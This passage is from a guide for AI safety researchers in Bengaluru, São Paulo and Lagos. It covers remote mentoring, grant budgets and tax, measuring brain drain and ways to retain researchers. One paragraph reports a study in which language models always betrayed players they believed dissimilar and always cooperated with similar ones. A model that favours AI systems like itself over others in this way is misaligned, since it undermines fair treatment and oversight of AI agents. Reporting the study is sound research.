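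Kavya can still have a mentor in Berkeley if one of them is a little flexible about working hours. At 7am on a Tuesday in Bengaluru, it's 5:30pm on Monday in Berkeley. She could send her results on Monday evening, her mentor could read them during the day, and they could discuss them before Kavya leaves for work. If she misses the call, she may lose a whole day, so she should always have a second task to work on.

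One-off events are harder to move. According to SPAR, its December 2025 demo day ran from 8am to 1pm Pacific time. That was 1pm to 6pm in São Paulo and 5pm to 10pm in Lagos, but 9:30pm to 2:30am in Bengaluru, where the half-hour of the careers fair reserved for SPAR participants began at 1am. Kairos could fix this by adding a second, shorter session at a time that suits Asia.

### What a $30,000 grant is worth in Bengaluru

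A grant lets someone do research without finding an employer first. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* takes applications all year and typically gives individuals and organisations $10,000 to $150,000. It opened in 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The old fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, averaging a little over $40,000. EA Funds started the new one with only about $1 million and warned that replies would be slow at first, so Kavya shouldn't resign before she hears back. Some managers of the old fund planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*.

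EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* explains that many countries tax a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income. EA Funds advises applicants to budget for tax advice. Suppose Kavya gets a $30,000 grant for a year. The fees and costs here are assumptions, and the tax is roughly what she would owe on this income at India's default rates.

| | Amount |
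|---|---|
| Grant | $30,000 |
| Transfer fees and exchange costs, at 2% | −$600 |
| Computing | −$5,000 |
| Income tax, at 12% of the remaining $24,400 | −$2,928 |
| Accountant and health insurance | −$800 |
| **Left to live on** | **$20,672** |

This comes to about $1,720 a month, compared with the $2,000 she takes home now. She would have to ask for about $34,000 to match her current pay, and should ask for more if she expects to spend a couple of months looking for work when the grant ends.

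American tax could cost her far more than any of these items. The IRS's *Withholding federal income tax on scholarships, fellowships and grants* gives a general withholding rate of 30% on taxable grants from American sources to nonresident foreigners, which would be $9,000 on a $30,000 grant. But UCLA's *Scholarships & Fellowships* explains that a grant for activity outside the United States doesn't count as American income, so the payer withholds nothing. SDSU's *U.S. Income Sourcing Rules* applies the same test to pay for services, which helps contractors too.

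Where the work is done therefore matters more than where the funder is based. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, an American funder, tells foreign grantees that they owe no American tax if all the funded research happens outside the United States. If Kavya spent part of her grant on three months in Berkeley, some of the grant could become taxable in the United States, so she should ask the funder to treat the visit separately.

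Before they pay, funders normally ask foreign grantees to fill in a short but confusing form called the W-8BEN. In *W-8BEN forms as a blocker to accessing grant funding*, Kyle asked for help for a group from Australia and New Zealand who couldn't work out the section on tax treaties. A grantee in Ireland replied that without the form the payer would withhold 30%, and described claiming an exemption under the Irish treaty. India has a tax treaty with the United States, but Brazil and Nigeria don't. Larissa and Emeka can't claim a treaty exemption, so they should state in writing that they will do all the work at home.

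Another organisation can hold the money for research costs. In *Seeking US nonprofit partner to manage grant for research*, a researcher in South Africa with partners in Türkiye was looking for an American nonprofit to do this. Most of their grant was for research costs, and they didn't want to pay tax and exchange costs on money they would never keep. The Social Change Nest offers a similar service from outside the United States. Kavya would save only about $100 this way if she can deduct her computing costs, and closer to $700 if she can't. She could instead ask the funder to pay the computing bill directly.

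### When remote mentoring goes wrong

None of these programmes publishes how many mentors disappear or projects collapse. Very few people in Arb Research's survey reported a bad experience, and those who did mentioned disappointing projects and poorly organised teams. People who dropped out were probably less likely to answer.

Most failures start small and are much easier to fix in the first month:

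| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor is absent | Two cancelled calls with no new date | Fix a weekly time before starting, agree on a second person to ask, and tell the organisers after the second missed call |
| The project is never finished | No result of any kind after four weeks | Cut the question down to one experiment, and write it up even if it fails |
| Unpaid hours keep growing | Two weeks in a row above the agreed hours | Put a weekly limit and an end date in writing, and ask for pay before any extension |
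| Nobody can give a reference | The mentor can't say which part of the work was hers | Own one part of the project, keep a short weekly log, and ask about a reference halfway through |

There is a predictable risk that mentors will be absent, because they have full-time jobs and may supervise several people in as little as two hours a week. Before accepting a place, Kavya should ask how many mentees the project has and who ran it last time. A mentor with six mentees and two hours a week can give her 20 minutes. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, which could help a lot if the managers also talk to the mentees. AI Safety Camp avoids part of the problem by making the project lead a working member of the team.

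A project is most likely to drag on when its first version is too ambitious. If Kavya's lie detector doesn't work in English by the fourth week, she shouldn't spend the next nine trying to make the Hindi version work. A clear report on why it failed would be more useful to her and to the next person who has the same idea.

It is hard to refuse unpaid work when the person asking may also write your reference. AI Safety Camp recommends that teams commit only to the programme's official length at first and continue if they work well together. Someone with savings can work unpaid for another three months, but Larissa may not be able to once her degree ends. She could offer to finish the paper within a fixed number of hours and ask the mentor to help her apply for a grant to fund any further work.

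The reference deserves the most attention because it's the best proof that Kavya has worked under supervision. A mentor who has spoken to Kavya only in group calls can confirm little more than that she took part. She should ask for at least one individual call a month and use it to explain a decision she made and what she would do differently.

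## Judging whether a local community is losing its best people

Suppose Larissa, who organises a student group in São Paulo, takes a job in London, and four other members leave in the same year. Her successor couldn't tell from the number of departures alone whether the group was training people for other cities. Her successor would also have to know how many people would have joined the group, and what they would be doing now, if nobody could leave.

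A community's problems can also cause departures rather than result from them. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on skilled emigrants of all kinds, gives the example of doctors, who may move abroad because conditions in hospitals are poor. A country with bad health care and many emigrant doctors therefore hasn't necessarily suffered from the emigration. Similarly, São Paulo has hardly any AI safety jobs, which is a reason to leave, but it would probably have hardly any even if everyone stayed.

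Counting the members who live abroad at a given moment doesn't help much either. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, a study of Indian inventors, work out what share of a group will be abroad once the flows in and out have settled down:

share abroad = a / (a + b + g)

Here *a* is the share of people at home who leave each year, *b* is the share of those abroad who return each year, and *g* is the yearly growth of the whole group. Suppose the group grows by 5% a year. If 10% leave and 10% return each year, 40% will be abroad, and the same is true if only 4% leave and 1% return. But far more people come back with new skills and contacts in the first case than in the second.

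### A test for gain or loss

To turn the definition of brain drain into a test, let T0 be the number of people a community would train if nobody could leave, and T1 the number it trains when leaving is possible. A share *m* of the T1 people leave, and a share *r* of those leavers come back. The community ends up larger than it would otherwise have been if

T1(1 − m + mr) > T0

Suppose São Paulo would train 20 people if they all had to stay, but trains 30 because some join in the hope of a fellowship abroad. If 40% leave (12 people) and a quarter of those return (three), the city has 30 − 12 + 3 = 21 trained people. That is one more than if nobody could leave, even though nine have left for good.

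A small change in any of the numbers can reverse the answer:

| What changes | Calculation | Trained people at home | Compared with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 × (1 − 0.4 + 0.1) | 21 | +1 |
| Only a tenth of leavers return | 30 × (1 − 0.4 + 0.04) | 19.2 | −0.8 |
| No leavers return | 30 × (1 − 0.4) | 18 | −2 |
| Half leave, and a quarter of them return | 30 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.125) | 18.75 | −1.25 |
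| The hope of leaving attracts five extra people, not ten | 25 × 0.7 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| The hope of leaving attracts 20 extra people | 40 × 0.7 | 28 | +8 |

In the original example, the community breaks even if two of the 12 leavers return. If it loses 10% of its people for good, it needs to train only 11% more than it otherwise would. If it loses 30%, it needs to train 43% more, and if it loses half, twice as many. T0 is the hardest number to find, because nobody can observe what would have happened if members had been unable to leave.

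### When the strongest leave

The test gives everyone equal weight, but an organiser who worries about losing the best people doesn't. Suppose one person in five is good enough to supervise others and counts as three ordinary members. If nobody could leave, São Paulo would have four strong people and 16 others, together worth 28 ordinary members. When people can leave, it trains six strong people and 24 others. Suppose four of the strong and eight of the others leave, and a quarter of each group comes back. São Paulo then has three strong people and 18 others, which is 21 people instead of 20, but they are worth 27 ordinary members instead of 28.

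The weight of three for a strong member is a guess. With a weight of two, the two totals are equal, and with a weight of five, the community's total falls from 36 to 33. A group that depends on one or two people to check everyone's experiments should use a high weight.

The most able people seem to leave more often, at least in science and engineering. Batista and colleagues report that 62% of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exams for India's leading engineering universities, the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), are abroad. Agrawal and colleagues cite an older study in which 31% of 1970s graduates of the IIT in Mumbai had settled abroad, compared with 7.3% of Indian engineers in general. AI safety fellowships also turn down nearly all their applicants, but they select for research, and a member who is good at running a reading group may be more useful to a community in São Paulo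 than one who gets into MATS.

The test also counts trained people who don't use their training. If São Paulo has two paid safety positions, it will have two paid safety researchers whether 20 or 21 trained people live there. If one of them leaves, the position opens for somebody else, and the main losses are in quality and volunteer time. Batista and colleagues similarly argue that the benefit of extra training to a country depends on whether employers there can use it.

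### What happened to high achievers, nurses and programmers

No study has measured all four numbers for AI safety researchers, but economists have measured some of them for other groups.

Gibson and McKenzie, in *The Economic Consequences of ‘Brain Drain’ of the Best and Brightest*, studied the top academic performers at secondary schools in five countries. They used school and government records to list 4,131 people who had finished school between 1976 and 2004, then tried to find them all through old schools, families, phone books and classmates. They interviewed 1,240 of them, who were living in 45 countries. The migration figures below are for those aged 22 or over.

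| Country | Share of list interviewed | Had ever moved abroad | Abroad when surveyed | Share of leavers who had returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 15% | 60% | 38% | 37% |
| Micronesia | 33% | 84% | 41% | 51% |
| New Zealand | 44% | 68% | 44% | 35% |
| Papua New Guinea | 34% | 37% | 10% | 74% |
| Tonga | 73% | 86% | 48% | 44% |
| **All five** | **30%** | **65%** | **36%** | **45%** |

Nearly half of those who had left were back. A community with the overall rates would still have to train about 56% more people than otherwise to avoid shrinking. Papua New Guinea's return rate was high partly because scholarships required students to go home and its citizens had few ways to emigrate.

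Gibson and McKenzie selected people by their school results rather than their profession, because people may choose a profession in order to emigrate, or leave it if they stay. A list of Brazilian AI safety researchers would have the same problem, because it would include those who found jobs in London and miss those who stayed in São Paulo and went to work for a bank. The study's weakness is that they didn't interview most of the people on their list, especially in Ghana, and less successful people were probably harder to find.

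The best evidence that the chance of leaving attracts people to a field comes from nurses. The United States greatly increased the number of visas available to foreign nurses in 2000 and suddenly cut it in 2007. Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, compared Philippine provinces that had long sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few. For each additional nurse who left, about nine more qualified in the Philippines, although a former health secretary had predicted that the country would be "bled dry of nurses". Total enrolment in nursing degrees rose from 90,000 in 2000 to over 400,000 in 2006 and fell after the visa cut, a pattern that is hard to explain by anything except the visas.

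But a smaller share of the extra graduates passed the licensing exam, and those who failed couldn't work as nurses at home. Most of the new students seem to have switched from other subjects, so the country may have lost teachers or engineers. Abarcar and Theoharides don't assess whether the country was better off overall.

Two conditions made the gain possible. American pay was about 13 times what graduates earned in the Philippines, so even a small chance of a visa was attractive. Private colleges could also add nursing courses quickly, but Abarcar and Theoharides doubt that universities in sub-Saharan Africa could do the same.

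AI safety meets something like the first condition, because fellowships and hub jobs pay very well by Indian or Brazilian standards and few applicants get one. Introductory courses are also easy to expand. Supervision is harder to expand, although SPAR has managed it. If a local group can teach a course to 100 people but supervise only five, the hope of leaving will probably bring it many beginners but produce few researchers.

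Nigerians can no longer get a J-1 visa, so fewer members of a Lagos group will leave for American fellowships. But the nursing result suggests that the group may shrink anyway if some members joined because of those fellowships.

The case of Indian programmers is closer to Kavya's. In *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, Khanna and Morales (2024) used changes in the H-1B cap and in American demand for foreign workers to examine which fields of study and occupations Indians chose. When the number of migrants to the United States from a particular region and occupation rose by 1%, local employment in that occupation rose by 0.56%. Young workers accounted for most of the response.

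This is a smaller absolute gain than in nursing. Around 2000, India had about two IT workers for every Indian-born IT worker in the United States. At that ratio, there would be roughly one extra worker at home for each extra migrant, compared with about nine in nursing.

Khanna and Morales also used a model of both economies to simulate what would have happened if half as many Indians had moved on H-1Bs between 1995 and 2010. Compared with that scenario, the actual level of migration made Indian IT output 25% higher in 2010. When the model didn't let people choose their occupation, India lost from the migration instead. Anyone who assumes that T1 equals T0 will therefore find a brain drain whenever someone leaves for good.

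The 25% figure depends on the model. India also had software companies ready to hire people who didn't get a visa, but Bengaluru has no comparable set of AI safety employers. Someone who learns interpretability hoping to go to Berkeley, and doesn't get in, will probably go back to ordinary software work.

Most of the encouraging evidence comes from large middle-income countries. Batista and colleagues warn that results may differ in poorer and more fragile countries, where people have less chance to study or invest. IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* also finds the benefits mainly in a limited number of large middle-income countries. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, still rank the effects of brain drain among the most disputed questions in the study of migration and development. A safety group with 30 members, even one in India,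 is probably more like a small country such as Tonga than a large one, because it has few people who can train others and one departure can end a course.

### What people abroad do for those at home

Emigrants can also help from a distance, which the test leaves out. Gibson and McKenzie found that the high achievers abroad rarely helped firms at home with trade or investment, but often told people about opportunities to study and work abroad. That information is useful to someone like Kavya but may increase departures.

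Agrawal and colleagues examined how much inventors in India learned from Indians abroad, using 793 patents that inventors in India applied for between 1981 and 2000. They matched each earlier patent that an inventor cited with one of the same age and type that the inventor hadn't cited, and used surnames to identify Indians abroad. A patent by somebody else in India was 81% more likely to be the cited one than a patent by an unconnected foreigner, while a patent by an Indian abroad was only 13.5% more likely. So on average, an inventor who left became much less useful to those who stayed.

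There were two partial exceptions. First, being in the same country made no clear difference in computers and communications, the field closest to AI safety, but this result comes from only 105 patents and is very imprecise. Second, Indians abroad contributed more to India's most cited inventions than to its average ones. Much of their influence ran through multinational companies, where an inventor in Bengaluru cited a colleague at the same firm in another country.

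In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, no country benefits from having more than half its inventors abroad, however helpful they are, because each departure leaves one fewer person at home to use that help. For a small local group, having more than half its members abroad is a reasonable warning sign.

The evidence on inventors moving between the European Union and the United States is more favourable. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, followed them through European patent records and found that after moving they applied for 33% more patents a year than similar inventors who stayed. Their former collaborators at home applied for 16% more a year than the collaborators of similar inventors who stayed.

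One inventor in the data, Jean Calvignac, had over 40 patents and more than 100 collaborators, most of them French, before leaving France for North Carolina in 1998. Calvignac kept working with some of them, and about half of the new collaborators after the move were also in French laboratories. Few AI safety researchers from São Paulo will have a network like this when they leave. If Larissa leaves before she has published with anyone at home, she will have no co-author there to keep helping.

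The results from Prato and from Agrawal and colleagues can both be right. Prato measured the effect on people who had already worked with the person who left, while Agrawal and colleagues looked at all inventors in India, most of whom had never met the emigrants. So an organiser should expect a departure to help a few close collaborators and do less for everyone else.

The losses from emigration can come well before the gains. Prato simulated a European tax cut large enough to end the net outflow to the United States. It raised Europe's productivity growth by 3% for the first 25 years, then lowered it by 3% in the long run because less knowledge came back from America. These percentages are proportions of the growth rate, so the long-run loss is only about 0.04 percentage points a year. Batista and colleagues cite a study of eastern Europe in which productivity fell by 6% as educated workers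 left for richer EU countries, though firms adjusted over time. Many people in AI safety expect the most important decisions about AI to come much sooner than 25 years from now, so early losses should matter more to them than to an economist.

People who return can help the community more than the test assumes. In one study that Batista and colleagues describe, when an African scientist with American training came home, colleagues who had never left published 12% more. In another, Fulbright scholars who had to go home were cited 90% more in their home countries than a comparison group. Kahn and MacGarvie found that going back to a poor country sharply reduced scientists' output, so returning may hurt the scientist even when it helps the community.

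### Where AI researchers train and work

A place can lose researchers and still grow quickly. China had a net loss of AI researchers in Carnegie's count, but it trained so many new ones that the departures had little effect on its growth.

More than half of the people named on papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had never left China to study or work, according to Semafor's description of a study by the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. The study treats this as evidence that China no longer needs Western influence to produce excellent AI researchers. The figure doesn't establish that, because those who stayed may have learned from colleagues or teachers who had been abroad. It does show that a researcher can reach the top of the field without emigrating, if the country has good universities and an employer like DeepSeek.

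Brazil, India and Nigeria would need their own figures. Carnegie's method would leave out anyone who never published at a leading conference. It would not count Kavya, who has no publications, whether she stayed in Bengaluru or moved to Berkeley.

### What organisers in AI safety have seen

The direct evidence of brain drain in AI safety is mostly testimony. In 2023 an organiser of Condor Camp, a Brazilian programme that has since closed, wrote about recently meeting a few people who had found the arguments for AI safety convincing and left poorer countries to train on fellowships. They had ended up at AI companies doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Such departures look worse than ordinary brain drain, because the local community loses a member and AI safety doesn't gain a researcher.

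These stories made the organiser more worried that building up the field might do harm. But the organiser didn't say how many people had left in total, so readers can't tell from the stories whether this happens to one leaver in three or one in 50. The organiser also pointed out that the line between safety and capabilities work is often unclear. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions better may be doing both.

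The same organiser suspected that local programmes make little difference to the most talented people, who would get opportunities abroad anyway. If so, the group in São Paulo shouldn't blame itself when they leave or take credit when they succeed. It would mainly make a difference to people who wouldn't have found the field without it.

Some groups lose people who never leave the country. Money for experimental projects became scarce in late 2022 after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded a lot of AI safety work. The Condor Camp organiser reported that some people in poorer countries had found other work by the time funding arrived, or no longer wanted to depend on it. Many had families to help support and couldn't wait. An organiser who records only departures for Berkeley or London would miss them.

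Other organisers worry less. One who ran an effective altruism group in Hungary thought members should decide for themselves where to live, and that many would stay for personal reasons. People who move can still give talks online and meet promising newcomers one to one. This organiser also argued that if a few very committed people account for most of a group's impact, helping them increase their impact is worth more than protecting the group.

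That is a good argument if the aim is to do as much as possible for AI safety worldwide. It is weaker if the group is doing something that nobody in London will do, such as testing safeguards in Portuguese. Hungarians can work in other EU countries without a visa and easily come home for a weekend, so the Hungarian group may keep in closer contact with people who leave than a group in Lagos could.

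A single departure matters a lot in the smallest communities. An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, estimated that no more than about ten people were doing AI safety work in Africa, most of them alongside other jobs. If there were ten, losing one would remove 10% of the field on the continent. The true number is probably higher, since a reader replied with several organisations, one of which was new to the organiser. But organisers who don't know who is already working nearby can't tell how much a departure has weakened their community.

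The alumni figures from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether a local community is losing its best people, because neither Kairos nor Anthropic breaks down its hiring results by home country. Nobody appears to have published how many people from a local group left, what they did next and how many came back.

### How to follow one cohort for three years

An organiser can find this out by keeping a spreadsheet of members, with their consent, and persistently following up with them. The most important step is to decide whom to track before anyone leaves, as Gibson and McKenzie did. Larissa could include everybody who completes her group's course in 2027. If she waited until 2030 and listed the members she remembered, she would probably think first of those who had become successful abroad.

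| When | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | City, current work, and nationalities | Shows who could move easily |
| At the start | Whether they would have joined if all jobs and fellowships abroad were closed to them | Gives an estimate of T0 |
| At the end of the course | A private rating of each person's work by two mentors | Shows whether the strongest leave |
| After one year | City, work, and plans to move or return | Catches early departures and people who give up |
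| After one year | For leavers, whether they would have found a way abroad without the group | Separates the group's influence from other causes |
| After three years | City, work, any period abroad, and hours spent helping the group in the past three months | Gives *m* and *r*, and shows who helps from a distance |

The mentors have to rate people before they know who got a fellowship, because an acceptance from MATS would make anyone's work look better. A scale of strong, average and weak is enough. Larissa should also ask each member for a personal email address and the name of a friend who will know where they are, since university addresses often stop working after graduation.

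One year is too early to judge who has left for good, because a fellow who spends three months in Berkeley and then takes a long extension there may still be abroad. By three years, most people who left will have returned or settled somewhere. Some will still be partway through a doctorate, and Larissa should record them as abroad and note when they expect to finish.

The answers then fall into four groups:

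| | Works on AI safety | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **At home** | The community and the field both keep a researcher | Nobody has left, but neither has a researcher |
| **Abroad** | The community loses a researcher whom the field keeps | Both lose a researcher |

Larissa should do the calculation twice, once for everyone with training and once for those who work on safety. For the second calculation she also has to adjust T0, because some of the 20 people who would have joined anyway would have ended up at banks. Two people should independently classify the jobs, using short descriptions without names, because they will be tempted to count a friend's job at an AI company as safety work.

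Suppose 30 people complete the course, and 20 of them (T0) had said at the start that they would have joined even if they could never leave. Three years later, Larissa finds 27 of the 30. Seventeen have never left, two have come back and eight are abroad. The city has at least 19 of the trained people, and 22 if the three she couldn't find are all in São Paulo. Because T0 falls within that range, she can't tell whether the community has gained or lost.

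Combining her figures with those of four similar groups would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't solve this problem. If the other groups had the same results, the five groups together would have between 95 and 110 people at home, compared with a T0 of 100. It would help more to find the three missing people by checking public profiles and asking their friends. She should note how she learned each answer.

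The estimate of T0 is the weakest part. Members may say they would have joined anyway because that answer sounds more committed, which would make T0 too high and the group's result look worse than it is. Larissa needs only the total, so she could collect the answers anonymously, which would help.

Changes in visa rules offer another check. An organiser in Lagos could compare how many people applied for the course before and after Nigerians lost access to the J-1. If applications fell there but kept rising at a group in São Paulo, where the J-1 is still available, the hope of leaving was probably one reason people applied. With only two cities, though, a change of organiser or a new course at a local university could produce the same pattern.

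A volunteer can manage this work. Contacting 30 people twice, at 15 minutes each time, takes 15 hours over three years, plus perhaps another ten to track down those who don't reply. Larissa may have left by then too, so she should give the list to someone who plans to stay.

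## Giving researchers reasons to stay or return

Suppose Larissa's records show that the strongest members of her São Paulo group leave and don't come back. She and her funders could create training and jobs at home, or make it easier to return. Nobody appears to have tested whether such measures keep AI safety researchers from leaving. Most of the evidence comes from tropical medicine, AIDS research and Chinese science, where governments and UN agencies have tried similar measures for decades.

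### A full fellowship in Cape Town

Ten people took part in the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are good for everyone. AI Safety South Africa, a nonprofit, ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund it and oversaw the research, the University of Cape Town provided an academic base, and Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS fellowship for researchers from other fields, helped with operations. Two other funders contributed, and the company Lambda supplied computing power.

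Over 1,000 people applied for the fellowship, and about one in 100 got a place. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. According to the listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, at least 30% of places were for South Africans, and foreigners had to come on visitor visas. The organisers wrote in their funding appeal on Manifund that they hoped to give African researchers a way into the field, supply African universities with safety researchers, and offer an alternative to people whom visa rules keep out of the hubs.

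They budgeted about $20,500 per fellow, or $205,000 for ten. MATS pays $19,200 in stipends alone for 12 weeks, before housing and travel.

| Item | Share of budget | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Housing | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 |
| Flights and other travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
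| Meals, overheads, fees and reserve | 23% | $4,715 |

The organisers had money for only six fellows when they made the appeal. They wanted 12 to 15, because fellows learn a lot from one another, and called the small cohort their most urgent risk. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places.

The fellows produced research that people outside Cape Town could use. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Six of the models always betrayed a player they believed was 0% similar to them and always cooperated with one they believed was 100% similar. Kundu was a fellow, and three of the co-authors were at Carnegie Mellon University.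 *Habermolt* (2026) describes a website, built by two other fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Omer Abead worked on a test of whether agents know when to share private information.

It is much less clear whether the fellowship kept anyone in Africa. By July 2026, Low and Duys were co-founders of Habermolt and senior software engineers at Change.org, a petition website, according to the biographies in their paper *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. The foundation's June announcement didn't list later jobs for any of the ten. A funder who wants to copy the fellowship should ask where each of them now lives and works, starting with the South Africans.

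Cape Town has at least attracted a second programme. PIBBSS held its summer 2026 fellowship in London, then chose Cape Town for about 20 researchers from November 2026 to February 2027. But they could all leave when the programme ends. In London, about 70% of recent Pivotal fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. At Cape Town's rates, a stipend and housing for another six months would cost about $22,000 per fellow. An organiser with $205,000, enough for ten fellows without extensions, might do better to take seven and extend the stay of the best two or three.

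### Paid posts, and an office for visitors

A fellow who wants to stay in Cape Town needs an employer or doctoral funding. One possible employer is the university, which launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in October 2025. The hub plans three years of research, training and policy work, according to ITWeb (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation funds PhD students at any accredited university in the world. One of them, Claude Formanek, was studying in Cape Town and became a research manager for the fellowship. An outside grant can therefore provide a local group with a supervisor, if a local professor will take the student.

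Paying for a small team costs more. For São Paulo, Larissa might assume:

| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| One senior researcher | $60,000 |
| Two junior researchers | $60,000 |
| Employer's taxes and benefits, at 30% | $36,000 |
| Computing | $10,000 |
| Three desks | $5,000 |
| Two visits by mentors from abroad | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **$179,000** |

This costs nearly as much as the Cape Town cohort, but it employs three people for a year instead of training ten for three months.

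The senior researcher matters most. TDR, a tropical disease programme based at the World Health Organization, has funded researchers and laboratories in poorer countries since the 1970s. *Strengthening Research Capacity* (Ogundahunsi, Vahedi et al., 2015) describes a 1991 review which found that committed leadership and long-lasting links with other institutions predicted a grant's success better than the lead scientist's academic qualifications, which were a poor guide. TDR later tried to develop leaders directly by awarding ten training grants in 2007, but it lost touch with the heads of the researchers' institutions and ended the scheme in 2010. Universities also tend to give new PhDs so much teaching that they have little time for research. If Larissa's funder pays for a university post, the contract should limit the teaching.

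A shared office is cheap, at about $140 a month per person in the Cape Town budget. It won't keep people who have no income, but it could make staying more attractive to those with grants or remote jobs. It also gives visiting mentors somewhere to work. One of Kundu's co-authors, Ratip Emin Berker of Carnegie Mellon, attended the fellowship's opening retreat as an assistant mentor. They might have written the paper together anyway, but studies of conferences also suggest that short meetings lead to collaborations. A two-week visit early in a project is probably more useful than one at the end, when it is too late to change the design.

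### Short visits with a job to return to

Local employers can also hold people's jobs open while they train in a hub. This costs employers little if a fellowship such as MATS pays for the visit. Having a job to return to would also strengthen Kavya's case for a J-1 visa.

For some of its grants, TDR required candidates to have worked for an organisation in a low- or middle-income country for at least a year, and to have a contract that promised them the same or an equivalent job afterwards. Halpaap, Vahedi and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries*, found that 96% of the trainees who answered a survey had returned to their home region after their degrees.

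That figure overstates the scheme's success. Only 77 of 304 trainees took part in the survey, and TDR had probably lost touch with some of those who emigrated. About 65% of the 77 had studied in their home region, so they had never left it. If the three or so who stayed in rich countries were all among the other 27, about 89% of those who left came back. People with a secure job at home are also more likely to return, regardless of where they went or what their contract requires.

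Njoroge, writing for SciDev.Net, reported that only 31% of Indian trainees and 64% of Chinese trainees in an American programme for AIDS researchers returned home, the lowest rates of any country. The length of the training made no apparent difference, so researchers on a 12-week visit aren't necessarily more likely to return than those who stay a year. Some institutions in the programme asked trainees to sign an agreement to return, but *Strategies for Aspiring Biomedical Researchers in Resource-Limited Environments* warns that this can't guarantee they will.

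TDR also shortened the time away through "sandwich" doctorates, in which students took courses abroad, did their research at home, and went back abroad to write up. Over 85% of grantees from the years when TDR used this model returned home and stayed active in their field. Larissa's plan to spend three months with MATS and then continue her project from São Paulo is similar, except that she has no job to return to.

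Training in a nearby country may work as well as training in a rich one. Halpaap and colleagues compared 15 Africans who had studied in rich countries with 20 who had gone to Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and found no difference between the groups' answers about their careers. The groups are too small to settle the question, but the result gives some support to fellowships like Cape Town's.

### China's payments to returning scientists

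China has spent heavily to bring scientists home. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, offered researchers under 40 a subsidy of 500,000 yuan and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan, according to Inside Higher Ed. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the combined total is about $210,000 to $500,000 per researcher. Recipients had to work in China full-time. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) counts 3,535 people in the programme.

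Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, studied its first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. They compared 339 scientists who accepted an offer with 73 who refused one. (A summary, Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, gives 399 instead of 339.)

| Before the move | Accepted | Refused |
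|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

China's programme mostly attracted good scientists who didn't yet have their own laboratories. Those who already had one stayed abroad, even when China offered them a lot of money.

Shi and colleagues then matched the returnees with scientists who had similar education and early careers but stayed in universities abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27% more papers overall and 2.4 times as many as last author. Funding and team size explained much of the difference. Among scientists with similar levels of both, returnees had 1.4 times as many last-author papers as those abroad.

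The 27% may be too high. In *Bootstrapping Science?*, a preliminary study of the same programme, Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) found that returnees' output fell at first and then recovered, with no net change over six years. The results may differ because the two studies used different comparison groups. The increase in last-author papers is easier to believe, since a scientist who is given a laboratory will naturally publish as its head.

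A nonprofit in São Paulo can't copy China's offer in full. Bringing back one researcher cost at least as much as the whole Cape Town cohort. China also had universities ready to offer permanent posts and plenty of students to work in the new laboratories. Without those, a returning researcher would have a large grant but nowhere to use it. But a nonprofit can copy one part of the offer by giving a returnee their own research question and a junior colleague, which someone in a junior job at a large AI company may not have.

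Smaller payments can help people when they first return. TDR's re-entry grants supported young scientists' research for two or three years after they came home. A university in Peru pays returning PhDs a relatively high salary for one or two years while they do research and look for funding. *Strategies for Aspiring Biomedical Researchers in Resource-Limited Environments* calls the scheme very successful but gives no return rate. But money doesn't solve every problem. Casamitjana, Vahedi and colleagues (2022) studied one-year placements for 91 researchers in *Benefits and barriers in a clinical research competency development scheme*. They found that most of the problems arose when fellows went back to institutions that had no plan for using their new skills.

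### Emigrants as remote mentors

For people who won't return, the cheapest option is to ask them for a one-hour call each week. At $50 each, 40 calls would cost $2,000 a year, and many emigrants would do it for nothing. J-PAL (2025), a network of economists who run randomised trials, notes that scientists in poorer countries who have contact with emigrants and other researchers in rich countries are more productive. This may be partly because productive scientists make these contacts more easily. The evidence is stronger for emigrants who came home.

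Mentoring alone probably won't persuade anybody to stay. It is most useful as a supplement to paid junior posts in a city with no senior researcher. Before people leave, while they still know the members, Larissa should ask them to be mentors, and should match each of them with one person instead of adding them to a group chat.

### How each measure fails

| Measure | How it fails | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
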